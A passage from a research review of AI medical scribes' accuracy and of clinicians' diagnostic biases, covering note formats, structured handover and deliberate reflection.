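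Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 450 such notes sentence by sentence. The notes came from 18 experiments with different instructions or procedures, mostly on the same 25 mock consultations. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support, which researchers call a hallucination. This is about two sentences in every five notes. The doctors judged that 44% of these hallucinations could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. They also marked 3.45% of the transcript sentences as relevant information missing from the notes, but judged only 16.7% of these omissions to be that serious.

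The reviewers classed 43% of the invented sentences as plain fabrications and 30% as negations, where the note contradicted something said in the consultation, so most were not misplaced inferences. Another 10%, or 20 sentences, gave a condition a cause that nobody had stated. These are the clearest cases of the model adding its own conclusion to the record. Serious inventions were most common in the plan section.

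All the authors worked for Tortus, a company that makes a scribe, and they tested only a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. The more lasting lesson may be that the instructions mattered a lot. One revised prompt limited examination findings to signs, not symptoms, and allowed the model to mark a problem's status as "unknown". Across 25 notes, serious inventions fell from 4 with an earlier prompt to 1 with this one, and serious omissions fell from 24 to 10. The prompts also differed in several other ways, so the experiment cannot show which instruction helped.

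Another prompt in the series told the model to write "No known allergies" if the conversation did not mention any. If the doctor forgot to ask, the note would still contain a reassuring negative finding, just as a template can record a normal abdomen. The notes from that experiment had more serious inventions than those from the revised prompt, though again the two differed in many respects.

When the researchers had the model extract the facts first and write the note only from those, serious inventions rose from 4 to 25 and minor ones from 5 to 29, compared with the earlier structured prompt. GPT-5.4, a newer model, also did worse with its reasoning mode switched on (Faisal, 2026, *When Reasoning Hurts*). Its SOAP notes were less like the reference notes, and two models acting as judges rated them lower. Faisal did not score the four parts of the notes separately, so we can't tell whether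 the extra reasoning put more inference among the findings.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence about the objective part. They ran 142 consultations, some recorded with actors and some scripted, through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Language models searched the notes for possible errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each possible error, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes.

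Two of the three scribes included physical examinations in their notes on telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still described the rash under physical examination, recording the patient's account as the doctor's observation. The audit confirmed this kind of error in ten consultations, but the researchers could not calculate a rate because they did not know how many of the other consultations were remote.

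Other errors changed the status of a statement in different ways:

- A heart tracing that the patient still had to arrange with reception appeared in the note as done in clinic that day. All three scribes recorded planned tests as completed ones.
- A temperature that a patient had taken at home appeared among the clinic's measurements, as an impossible 13.7°C.
- A doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace. Two scribes recorded the splint as fitted.
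- A patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. The patient had chest pain, for which aspirin can be an urgent treatment.

The rash and the home temperature began as observations, but the notes left out their source. The heart tracing began as an intention. None of these required the scribe to reach a diagnosis. One scribe tended to leave diagnoses out. For example, a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note gave the resulting advice without naming the illness, so a reader would see the plan but not the reason for it.

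Errors about missing information also occur with better equipment. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a scribe with visual as well as audio input on simulated medication histories. The scribe got only 46 of 2,160 items wrong, but in one of them it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

### Why the error rates differ so much

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026) cites a review in which the share of invented content in AI-written medical summaries ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Rates differ partly because researchers count different things. If a note has about 29 sentences, as in the Asgari study, a rate of 1.47% per sentence can be consistent with a rate of 31.3% per note.

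The reviewer's standard matters even more. Fox and colleagues took a fifth of their notes and had the same model review the same candidates again, this time keeping anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Two clinicians who checked samples of the findings upheld 32 of 33, which suggests the strict count contains few false alarms. But they judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be real errors, so the strict count probably misses many.

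The two standards diverged sharply on text under the wrong heading. In that sample, the strict review confirmed 4.3% of such candidates and the lenient review confirmed 88.5%. A strict reviewer, told to reject a complaint whenever there is a defensible reason, can say that the information is somewhere in the note. But the heading may be a reader's only clue to whether the doctor saw the rash or only heard about it.

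Reviewers also have to decide whether a reasonable inference counts as an invention. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, tested this on AI-written notes from 100 consultations. A model that accepted only explicit statements flagged 35.2% of the claims. When the researchers told it to accept reasonable medical inferences and gave it reference material, it flagged 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human reviewers flagged. The researchers, who work for Augnito, another scribe company, argue that the stricter standard penalizes good clinical reasoning.

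That argument is sound for the assessment, where inference belongs. If a patient describes burning pain after meals and takes antacids, a note may suggest an ulcer even if the doctor never said the word. The argument is weaker for the objective part. Under the more lenient standard, "in no acute distress" is acceptable whenever the patient's pulse, blood pressure and similar measurements are normal. But the phrase usually reports how the patient looked to the examiner, which those measurements do not establish. The doctor may well have looked without commenting, and can confirm the phrase before signing, but until then it is a guess recorded as a finding. The standard also allows support for a claim to come from any part of the consultation, so a patient's description of a rash could count as support for an examination finding.

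It is not clear whether AI scribes do this more often than doctors. Asgari's team found that notes clinicians wrote from the same kind of transcript had slightly more inventions than the AI notes, but fewer omissions. Fox and colleagues cite another vendor's comparison, in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes. Omission is the most common error in several other audits. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025), it accounted for 83% of one product's errors and 54% of another's.

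*AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) points out that after a clinician checks and signs a draft note, colleagues can still copy it, and other AI tools can summarise it or assign billing codes from it. An examination invented for a telephone call could then end up in a later record, backed by a doctor's signature but with no recording attached.

### What readers look at

The clinician's signature protects the record only if someone reads the findings, and readers seem to spend little time on them. Brown, Marquard and colleagues (2014), in *What do physicians read (and ignore) in electronic progress notes?*, tracked doctors' eyes as they read notes and then asked them to hand the patient over aloud. The doctors concentrated on the "Impression and Plan" section and read vital signs, laboratory results and medication lists very quickly, even when those sections were longer. Only 9% of what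 they said in the handover came from outside the impression and plan.

Much of the material they skimmed was data the software had imported automatically, and Brown and colleagues suggest that designers rethink how much of it to include. Skimming may be sensible when half the text is repeated, but it means that readers could repeatedly miss a finding in the objective part that nobody had observed. The study did not plant errors to test whether readers caught them.

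Some clinicians have responded by moving the assessment and plan to the front of the SOAP note, which makes it an APSO note. This order suits the way many doctors already read. When 16 primary care doctors prepared for simulated visits, they usually went to the assessment and plan first. It is less certain whether the order changes what readers take away. In a small eye-tracking experiment on section order, seven readers differed widely in how they read, and the time they spent on a section did not predict how much of it appeared in their summaries.

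APSO makes the author's conclusion easy to find in a long note, which helps a doctor with a few minutes per patient, but it also puts the conclusion before the evidence. A colleague who reads a SOAP note from the top can form her own view from the breathless man's symptoms and examination before she reaches the diagnosis. In an APSO note, she reads "heart failure most likely" first and then has to judge the crackles and the normal temperature already knowing the author's answer.

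## Does an early diagnosis change what clinicians look for?

Clinicians who see a possible diagnosis early behave differently afterwards. In studies of emergency visits, written cases and photographs, an early suggestion changed which tests doctors ordered, how long students spent reading and which features both groups reported seeing. It is harder to say how much of this is a mistake, because an early diagnosis is often right and a sensible doctor should make some use of it.

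### Anchoring and premature closure

Anchoring means giving an early piece of information too much weight and adjusting too little afterwards. *The Influence of a Tentative Diagnosis on the Identification of Features* (LeBlanc, 2000) describes the classic demonstration by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel in front of volunteers, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. Although the wheel's number was irrelevant, the median estimate was 25% when it landed on 10 and 45% when it landed on 65.

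Premature closure means accepting a conclusion and ceasing to weigh alternatives before the evidence warrants it. It can occur without anchoring, as when a doctor keeps an open mind through the history and the examination, then sees an enlarged heart on the X-ray and looks no further. Anchoring can also occur without premature closure. A doctor may read "heart failure" at the top of a note and order every sensible test, but still rate heart failure too highly when the results come back.

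Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017), in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, tried to measure how often anchoring and premature closure occur. They reviewed recordings of 70 simulated emergencies in which newly qualified doctors treated a patient simulator. Two assessors judged that anchoring occurred in 75.7% of the sessions and premature closure in 78.6%. Doctors who anchored were more likely to close early, and they took longer to reach a diagnosis. Yet about 85% of the sessions ended with the right diagnosis, typically after four minutes. The assessors' standard may partly explain why they found so many errors when most diagnoses were right. One item on their questionnaire counted against doctors who did not consider a thorough list of alternatives, but a doctor who immediately recognises low blood sugar in a fasting diabetic may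 not need one.

The claim that premature closure is a leading cause of diagnostic error rests largely on *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* by Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005). They collected 100 errors from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, then studied the records and interviewed the clinicians where they could. They identified 548 contributing factors, and premature closure was the most common single cause. Because the study included only errors, it cannot show how often doctors settle on a diagnosis early and are right.

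Knowing the outcome also affects the reviewers. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and pick out the biases in each from a list. The physicians picked an average of 1.75 biases when the outcome implied that the diagnosis was correct, and 3.45 when it implied an error. They also disagreed about which biases were present. Agreement on individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, almost no better than chance.

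The two assessors in the simulation study agreed much better, but they had first practised together on ten recordings and discussed their differences. They may have learned a shared convention that other experts would not apply. Studies that measure behaviour, such as which tests a doctor orders, avoid this problem because nobody has to identify a bias from a written account.

### Heart failure on the triage line

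The largest such study is *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023). In emergency departments at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, a triage nurse writes a short "patient visit reason" based on what each patient says, before the doctor sees them. For a breathless patient, it might read "SOB", for shortness of breath, or "SOB/CHF", which adds congestive heart failure.

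Ly and colleagues analysed 108,019 visits from 2011 to 2018 by patients who already had a diagnosis of heart failure and came in short of breath. The recorded reason for the visit mentioned heart failure in about 4,400 cases (4.1%). The researchers wanted to know whether doctors in those cases looked less often for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that also causes breathlessness and can be fatal. They counted a patient as tested if the doctor ordered a D-dimer blood test, either of two kinds of lung scan, or an ultrasound of the legs, where such clots often form.

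| Outcome | Visit reason mentioned heart failure | Visit reason did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time from arrival to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Had a blood test used to assess heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Ly and colleagues adjusted these figures for age, other illnesses, the severity of the heart failure and several risk factors for clots. They also compared visits to the same doctor, so the results are not simply due to more cautious doctors seeing one group. All the differences were statistically significant except the last.

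The 30-day result is central to the argument for anchoring. The two groups had similar rates of embolism by then, which suggests that a mention of heart failure was little help in predicting that risk. If it had identified patients who were unlikely to have a clot, doctors would have been right to test them less. Ly and colleagues conclude that the mention was associated with a delay in finding clots.

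The evidence for equal risk is not very precise. The confidence interval for the 30-day difference runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher, so the true rate in the smaller group could be about a fifth lower or a third higher. The difference in diagnoses made during the visit depends on very few patients. Before adjustment, 0.05% of the visits that mentioned heart failure, about two people, ended with a diagnosis of embolism. The 30-day count could also miss clots that nobody looked for, although the researchers assume that an undetected clot would keep causing symptoms until someone found it.

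Ly and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses did not mention heart failure at random. Patients whose visit reason included it tended to have had the disease longer, with more hospital stays and fewer risk factors for clots. The adjustment covers those differences, but the data did not include whether a patient was coughing up blood or had a swollen leg, or what the nurse already knew about them. Patients may also have influenced the doctors directly, since someone who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell the doctor the same thing. In that case, an early conclusion would still influence the doctor's work, but rewording the triage form would not remove it.

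The patients were mostly men, with an average age of 72. The researchers do not know whether the delays harmed any of them, and they think anchoring contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes.

The paper suggests that doctors might anchor less if the form gave them the patient's signs and symptoms instead of a specific diagnosis, but the study did not test this change. Froom gave similar advice for the problem list. Leaving the disease off the form would remove useful history as well as the inference. "SOB/CHF" might mean that a breathless patient has a history of heart failure, which was true of everyone in the study, or that heart failure is causing today's breathlessness, which is an inference.

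Another experiment tested anchoring with information that should have had no influence. In *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015) gave 55 residents short referral letters and asked how likely a named disease was. Before one letter, some residents rated how strongly they agreed that more than 95% of young women who lose a lot of weight have an overactive thyroid. Others rated a statement that put the figure below 0.000001%. Both figures are absurd, yet across two such cases, the odds residents gave for the disease were 2.04 times as high after the statement that favoured it. A change of that size would raise an estimate of 30% to about 47%.

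The residents had only 90 seconds for each estimate, and some may have taken the statement as a hint from the examiners. Still, this experiment isolates anchoring better than the triage study does, because the starting numbers could not reasonably count as evidence.

### Distracting findings and reading time

To observe premature closure, researchers need some sign that a person has stopped considering alternatives. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used reading time as that sign in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*. They gave 58 fourth-year medical students 12 written cases based on real patients. Each case had three versions, with a distracting finding near the beginning, near the end or not at all. Each student read every case once, four in each version.

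A distracting finding is a prominent detail that points towards the wrong disease. In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer with pain in the upper abdomen has cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver. He drinks heavily, his liver feels irregular and his blood tests are abnormal. The version with the distracting finding also mentions that he had an operation for prostate cancer five years ago. Students who answered "recurrent prostate cancer" gave the wrong diagnosis that this detail suggests.

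The history, examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the computer timed how long each student spent on each. Two experts scored each diagnosis 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

| Average result | No distracting finding | Finding at the beginning | Finding at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Errors that matched the distracting finding | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
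| Reading time per word, in seconds | 0.490 | 0.436 | 0.463 |

The distracting finding clearly lowered accuracy. Students also read significantly faster when it came at the beginning, but not when it came at the end. The early finding would have saved them about 11 seconds on a 200-word case. Al Essa and colleagues interpret this as premature closure: students accepted the first plausible diagnosis and put less effort into the rest of the case. If they had been torn between two diagnoses, they should have read more slowly.

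The evidence that the finding's position mattered is weaker. The differences in accuracy and matching errors between early and late findings were not statistically significant. For reading time, the paper compares each version with the undistracted cases but does not report a direct test of early against late. Students read the laboratory screen fastest when the distracting finding came at the end, although the differences on that screen could easily be due to chance.

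The instructions may also have amplified the effect, as Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge. Students were told to imagine a busy emergency room, work as quickly as possible and remember that "the first impression is often correct". The researchers also point out that students might have kept considering the case but read mainly to confirm their first idea, which could save time too. Students did poorly even without a distraction, so doctors who know more might behave differently. However, *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* describes an earlier experiment in which similar distracting findings also lowered residents' accuracy.

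### How far a finding should move a doctor

In a reply titled *The stories the data can tell*, Norman (2026) questions whether the students' errors show bias at all. The researchers knew that the prostate cancer was a distraction, but to a student it was one more fact about the patient. A man who has had prostate cancer is more likely than other men to have it again, so Norman argues that even a perfectly rational reader would move towards the wrong diagnosis after reading about it.

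Bayes' theorem gives the size of the move that evidence justifies. For two competing diagnoses, it says:

odds after the finding = odds before × (chance of the finding with diagnosis A ÷ chance of the finding with diagnosis B)

Suppose a breathless patient has either heart failure or a pulmonary embolism, and at first the doctor considers them equally likely. The odds of heart failure are then 1 to 1, or simply 1. In this invented example, the doctor learns three things:

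- The patient has a history of heart failure. This is four times as common when heart failure is causing the breathlessness, so the odds are multiplied by 4.
- One calf is swollen. This is six times as common with an embolism, so the doctor divides the odds by 6.
- The patient is coughing up blood. This is three times as common with an embolism, so the doctor divides them by 3.

If the findings are independent of one another within each disease, the final odds of heart failure are 1 × 4 ÷ 6 ÷ 3, or 2 to 9, which is a probability of 18%. The order of the findings doesn't matter, because multiplication gives the same answer in any order. Without the history, the odds would be 1 to 18, a probability of about 5%. So if the patient really has an embolism, the history raises the probability of the wrong diagnosis from 5% to 18%, even though the doctor has made no mistake in using it.

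The order of the findings does change what the doctor believes along the way. If the history comes first, the probability of heart failure goes from 50% to 80%, then 40%, then 18%. If the blood result comes first and the history last, it goes from 50% to 25%, then 5%, then 18%. Two doctors who had each heard a different finding could reasonably choose different tests, but they should still agree once they have heard everything.

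A doctor who anchors will reach different answers depending on which finding comes first. Suppose she gives the first finding its full weight but adjusts the odds for each later one by only the square root of the proper factor, so a factor of 4 becomes a factor of 2. A doctor who closes early might instead stop considering findings as soon as either diagnosis reaches a probability of 80%.

| Final probability of heart failure | History, calf, blood | Blood, calf, history |
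|---|---|---|
| Uses every finding fully | 18% | 18% |
| Anchors on the first finding | 49% | 21% |
| Stops once a diagnosis reaches 80% | 80% | 5% |

The doctor who stops early never learns about the swollen calf if the history comes first. If he learns about the calf first, he stops there with the right diagnosis, but he is too sure of it.

An order effect is therefore better evidence of faulty reasoning than a drop in accuracy. By that standard, the student experiment supports much of Norman's criticism, because the distracting finding lowered accuracy wherever it appeared and its position had little effect. Norman says an AI model of Bayesian diagnosis gave the expected result on the cirrhosis case.

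But Bayes' theorem also limits how much a finding should change a doctor's estimate. In the example, the history justifies a probability of 18% for heart failure, not 49%. Showing that the students reacted by the right amount would require knowing how strongly each finding in each case supports each disease. Norman's argument does not include that information or explain why students read faster after an early distraction. Stopping early can be rational when reading takes a lot of time or effort, but here it saved only seconds.

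Results from earlier experiments differ on whether information has more influence when it comes first or last. LeBlanc describes one in which clinicians considered a patient with a new neurological problem and a normal brain scan. They were more likely to make the correct diagnosis, cancer that had spread to the brain, if they learned of the patient's previous lung cancer at the end. In another, each of ten cases contained equal evidence for two diseases, and clinicians tended to favour the disease whose evidence came first.

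LeBlanc's possible explanation is that the late news of lung cancer led doctors to reinterpret ambiguous earlier findings, whereas each item in the balanced cases supported only one disease and so could not be reinterpreted. If so, early information has the most influence when nothing later prompts the doctor to reinterpret it.

### A suggested diagnosis and the findings themselves

The arithmetic above assumes that the doctor's existing beliefs don't affect whether the calf looks swollen. Researchers at McMaster University in Canada have found reason to doubt such assumptions. *Believing is seeing* (LeBlanc, Brooks and Norman, 2002) addresses how a diagnostic hypothesis influences people's interpretation of clinical features. LeBlanc's thesis, which Brooks supervised, describes experiments on the same question in detail.

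In two of them, 20 medical students and 20 family medicine residents looked at photographs of patients' heads and shoulders. Most of the photographs came from textbooks or teaching collections and showed clear examples of a disease. Each came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, which was either correct or wrong but plausible. The participants then listed every clinically important feature they could see. Two experienced doctors had already decided which features each photograph showed, and which features of the wrong disease someone might think they saw.

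| Share of features reported | Correct diagnosis suggested | Wrong diagnosis suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Students: features of the correct disease | 49% | 35% |
| Students: features of the wrong disease | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Residents: features of the correct disease | 52.7% | 40.0% |
| Residents: features of the wrong disease | 8.4% | 23.8% |

A wrong suggestion made people miss features that were present and report others that were not. When the suggestion was liver cancer, students more often mistook a man's tan for jaundice, a yellowing of the skin, even though the whites of his eyes were white. A boy with mumps had swollen glands in front of his ears. Students who expected Cushing's disease, a hormone disorder, more often described this swelling as a "moon-shaped face", a typical sign of that disease.

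The design may have exaggerated the effect, because participants had to look for the features that would have led to the suggested diagnosis before they listed anything. Haste is a less likely explanation. In *Producing Biased Diagnoses With Unambiguous Stimuli*, Hannah and Brooks (2006) reproduced the bias towards a suggested category in a laboratory version of the task, with clear pictures, explicit rules and no time pressure. Suggestions also affect experts. In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992) attached invented case histories to difficult chest X-rays of possible bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. The histories changed how expert and novice radiologists rated both the features on the film and the diagnosis.

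LeBlanc also tested whether a second suggestion could undo the first. Students studied the photograph with one diagnosis in mind, then turned the page and read a competing one before they listed the features. Reading the correct diagnosis after the wrong one changed students' diagnoses more than the features they reported, although the diagnoses were supposed to depend on those features. Students chose the correct diagnosis in 35% of cases, compared with about 7% when they had seen only the wrong one. But they still reported 21.4% of the wrong disease's features, which was not clearly fewer than the 26.5% reported without the correction.

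This is a problem for any record that relies on separate headings. A student can write "moon-shaped face" under "objective" in good faith, and a colleague will take it as independent support for Cushing's disease, even though suspicion of the disease helped produce the finding. If the doctor later abandons the diagnosis, the finding may stay in the note. The experiments used photographs and X-rays, so they do not show that a doctor who expects heart failure is more likely to hear crackles, but this is plausible because trained listeners often disagree about the same recording.

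### When earlier information helps

The same experiments give a reason not to hide the suspected diagnosis from everyone who examines a patient. Students and residents noticed more of the real features when the suggested diagnosis was correct, and *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance* reports a similar benefit for experts. Experts and students also gained about 20% in diagnostic accuracy when someone described the key features to them, even though those features were clearly visible in the photographs.

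People who read diagnostic tests usually benefit from background information too. *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 studies in which the same people read the same tests with and without details of the patient. Overall, the details made readers more accurate, and they did not make readers significantly less accurate in any study. The benefit was smaller when researchers used real clinical information than when they made up plausible information.

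A later review by Yapp and colleagues covered 22 studies of medical imaging. In most of them, according to the trade publication Radiology Business, readers performed better when they had a case history. More recent analyses also considered where an abnormality was and whether there were several. In those analyses, readers with a history detected more real abnormalities but also raised more false alarms, and their overall performance did not change significantly.

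Even a real gain for the test reader may not help the doctor who receives the report. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006) gives an example from women with breast symptoms. Readers interpreted ultrasound scans with or without seeing an earlier mammogram (a breast X-ray). In a simple comparison, ultrasound appeared 4.6% more accurate when readers saw the mammogram. But the woman's doctor also has the mammogram, and the advantage was much smaller when the researchers compared the combined accuracy of the two tests.

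The doctor may count the same evidence twice. In the invented case of the breathless patient, a history of heart failure should multiply the odds of heart failure by 4. If a radiologist reads the history and leans towards heart failure because of it, the report already reflects that factor. A doctor who treats the report as independent may multiply by 4 again, which would raise the final probability of heart failure from 18% to 47% without any new finding. The doctor can avoid this only by knowing which information the radiologist had and how much it influenced the reading.

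So the benefits of withholding information depend on the reader's job. Someone responsible for the final diagnosis needs all the evidence. A radiologist's report is one piece of that evidence, and it may be more useful if they describe the image before reading the history, then read the history and look again. The first description would be independent of the history, and the history could still help them find something they missed. Loy and Irwig's review does not establish that this sequence works, and they called for research into the best way to provide clinical information.

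### Bias or missing knowledge

Researchers also disagree about why doctors follow a wrong suggestion. Graber and colleagues found that faulty or inadequate knowledge rarely caused errors. Most of the cognitive failures they identified involved putting the information together. This suggests that doctors usually know enough but make mistakes in reasoning.

*Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2024) takes the opposite view. It reviews research on fast, intuitive thinking and slow, analytical thinking, and concludes that both produce errors when clinicians lack access to the right knowledge. This contradicts a popular theory that biases in fast thinking cause errors and slow thinking corrects them. Al Essa and colleagues largely agree with Norman, even though they defend the idea of premature closure. They attribute it to confidence in a misleading early diagnosis, and argue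 that doctors resist such diagnoses when they know which findings distinguish similar diseases.

*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* tested that claim on 62 residents in the Netherlands. Availability bias means judging something more likely because an example comes easily to mind. The residents first worked through cases of certain diseases, then diagnosed new cases that looked similar but had different causes. Afterwards they saw a series of findings and had two seconds to decide whether each one belonged to a disease. Residents who knew the distinguishing findings better mistakenly repeated an earlier diagnosis an average of 0.35 times out of four chances, compared with 0.97 for the others.

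This is good evidence that residents with more detailed knowledge are less prone to bias, but the researchers could not assign knowledge at random, and residents who knew more may also have been more careful. The bias is also hard to produce reliably. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* did not replicate an earlier demonstration of it because the residents gave too few biased answers.

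General experience seems to help less than specific knowledge. In LeBlanc's study using photographs, residents were about as susceptible to a wrong suggestion as second-year students. In the simulated emergencies, all the new doctors knew how the relevant conditions present, yet the assessors still saw anchoring in three-quarters of the sessions.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as knowledge. A doctor who treats an embolism as heart failure might explain the next day, when asked, that a single swollen calf should have made her suspect a clot. A reviewer using Graber's categories could say that she had the knowledge but settled on a diagnosis too early. Norman could say that she lacked access to the knowledge when she needed it. Interviewing her afterwards would not show which description is right, because the question would give her a reminder she did not have at the bedside.

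## Can a change of format or procedure reduce diagnostic error?

Some procedures make diagnoses slightly more accurate in experiments, but nobody appears to have shown that a note format does. A doctor may know that a swollen calf suggests a clot and still not think of a clot at the bedside, where a form or procedure could remind her. Researchers have tried templates, checklists and courses on bias. Prompts about the particular case have generally worked better than advice to be careful.

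### Note formats

No controlled trial appears to have tested whether doctors diagnose more accurately when they write SOAP or problem-oriented notes than when they use another format. Froom's two comparisons from the 1970s did not favour the problem-oriented record. Later research has mostly measured the notes themselves.

*The effectiveness of training on daily progress note writing by medical interns* describes SOAP training for 150 interns at an Iranian hospital. Their average score for the objective part of the note rose from 25.3 to 71.3, and for the subjective part from 21.2 to 61.7. *Improving the Quality of Follow-Up Documentation* describes a teaching hospital in Sudan that introduced a SOAP template and audited 53 notes before the change and 50 after it. The share of notes with physical examination findings rose from 47.2% to 96.0%, and the share with a primary diagnosis from 49.1%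 to 100%.

A diagnosis in every note is useful to a colleague who takes over a patient, but the diagnosis could still be wrong. The examination figures also need caution, because a template that inserts a normal examination would raise them even if nobody had examined the patient.

Changing a note's format is unlikely to reduce diagnostic error much, partly because doctors often write the note after the visit, when they have already chosen a diagnosis and started treatment. Separate headings then help the next reader, but they don't make the author weigh the evidence again. Weed's standard data base could affect the diagnosis, but few hospitals adopted that part of his system. Since payment rules changed in January 2021, American doctors have had less need to document a set number of examination findings, according to *Problem-oriented documentation*. That removes a reason to pad the note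 but doesn't change how a doctor reaches a diagnosis.

### Structured handover

The best evidence that a fixed format can protect patients comes from handovers, in which one doctor passes patients to another at the end of a shift. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* explains that the night shift is risky because the doctor on duty has more patients, does not know most of them, and has less supervision. Amy Starmer and her colleagues developed I-PASS, a handover format with five elements. A handover for the invented 68-year-old man with breathlessness might go as follows.

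| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Stable now, but could get worse overnight |
| Patient summary | Breathless for two days, with crackles at both lung bases and swollen ankles. Heart failure most likely. Started a drug this afternoon to remove fluid. |
| Action list | Check his potassium at 10 p.m. |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | If he becomes more breathless or coughs up blood, consider a clot in the lungs |
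| Synthesis by receiver | The night doctor repeats the main points and asks questions |

Starmer and colleagues tested I-PASS, a change in how doctors talk to each other, in nine residency programmes in the United States and Canada and published the results in 2014. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* reports that medical errors fell by 23%. Preventable adverse events, meaning harm that better care would have avoided, fell by 30%.

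The study compared the same programmes before and after the change, so anything else that improved in the meantime could have contributed to the reduction in errors. Along with the headings in the I-PASS mnemonic, the programmes adopted a bundle of other measures, including training for residents and feedback from senior doctors who watched handovers. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* links the reduction in errors to the mnemonic and bundle together. Residents who know a senior doctor is listening may prepare better handovers in any format.

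I-PASS does not keep observations apart from inferences either. It opens with a judgement about how ill the patient is, and the summary combines the events, the doctor's assessment and the plan. The study found a drop in medical errors in general, such as a test that nobody followed up, and not only in wrong diagnoses. It is good evidence for a complete, rehearsed handover, but it provides almost no evidence on whether separating findings from conclusions improves the conclusions. The last element of I-PASS may matter most for a reader of records, because it gives the receiver a chance to catch a misunderstanding while the author is still there to correct it.

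Clinicians can also adopt a format without any visible benefit to patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handovers. Eight of the nine elements they targeted had improved 18 months after the change, but they found no statistically significant difference in readmissions or in complications such as urinary infections. That result does not contradict Starmer's, because many things besides a handover determine whether a patient gets an infection after surgery.

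Keeping up the practice is also difficult. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* identifies compliance as the most evident limitation of I-PASS and cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors.

### Structured reflection

Structured reflection comes closer to testing whether doctors reason better when they set out the evidence separately. It takes place before the diagnosis is final. In the version that Mamede and her colleagues have studied, often called deliberate reflection, the doctor works through these steps:

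1. Read the case and write down the most likely diagnosis.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings that should be present if the diagnosis is right, but are absent.
5. Name the diagnoses to consider if the first one is wrong, and make the same three lists for each.
6. Rank all the diagnoses and choose one.

Suppose the breathless man's doctor has now checked the veins in his neck, asked whether he has a cough, and seen his chest X-ray. The lists might look like this.

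| Diagnosis | Findings for | Findings against | Expected but absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Worse lying flat, crackles at both lung bases, both ankles swollen | Heart of normal size on the X-ray | Raised pressure in the neck veins |
| Chest infection | Crackles, fast breathing | Crackles on both sides, where infection more often affects one | Fever, cough |
| Scarring of the lungs | Crackles at both lung bases | Began only two days ago | Dry cough, signs of scarring on the X-ray |

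The doctor may still rank heart failure first, since neither alternative explains the swollen ankles, but has now written down two reasons to doubt it. A SOAP note would not have required those reasons, because a doctor can fill in its assessment using only the findings that fit the diagnosis.

The last column depends on careful records. The absence of fever counts against an infection because someone took the man's temperature. If nobody had looked at his neck veins, the doctor could not count raised pressure as absent and would have to go back and check.

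The order of the steps may matter too. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* suggests that the procedure may work only if doctors finish analysing one diagnosis before they think of the next. Some residents in that study learned the procedure and then recorded a video explaining it. Of the 17 videos analysed, 11 described it perfectly. The other six were each unclear about one of its distinctive parts: four about the order of the steps, and two about counting absent findings as evidence against a diagnosis. Teaching the procedure this way did not make residents more accurate than a control group on later cases.

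The best-known test is Mamede and colleagues' *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010). The participants were 36 internal medicine residents in Rotterdam, half in their first year and half in their second. They first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases, then diagnosed eight new cases without analysing them. Four of the new cases resembled the earlier ones but had different causes. Finally, the residents diagnosed those four again using structured reflection. The maximum score was 4.

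| Average score | First-year residents | Second-year residents |
|---|---|---|
| Cases unlike the earlier ones, without reflection | 1.42 | 2.19 |
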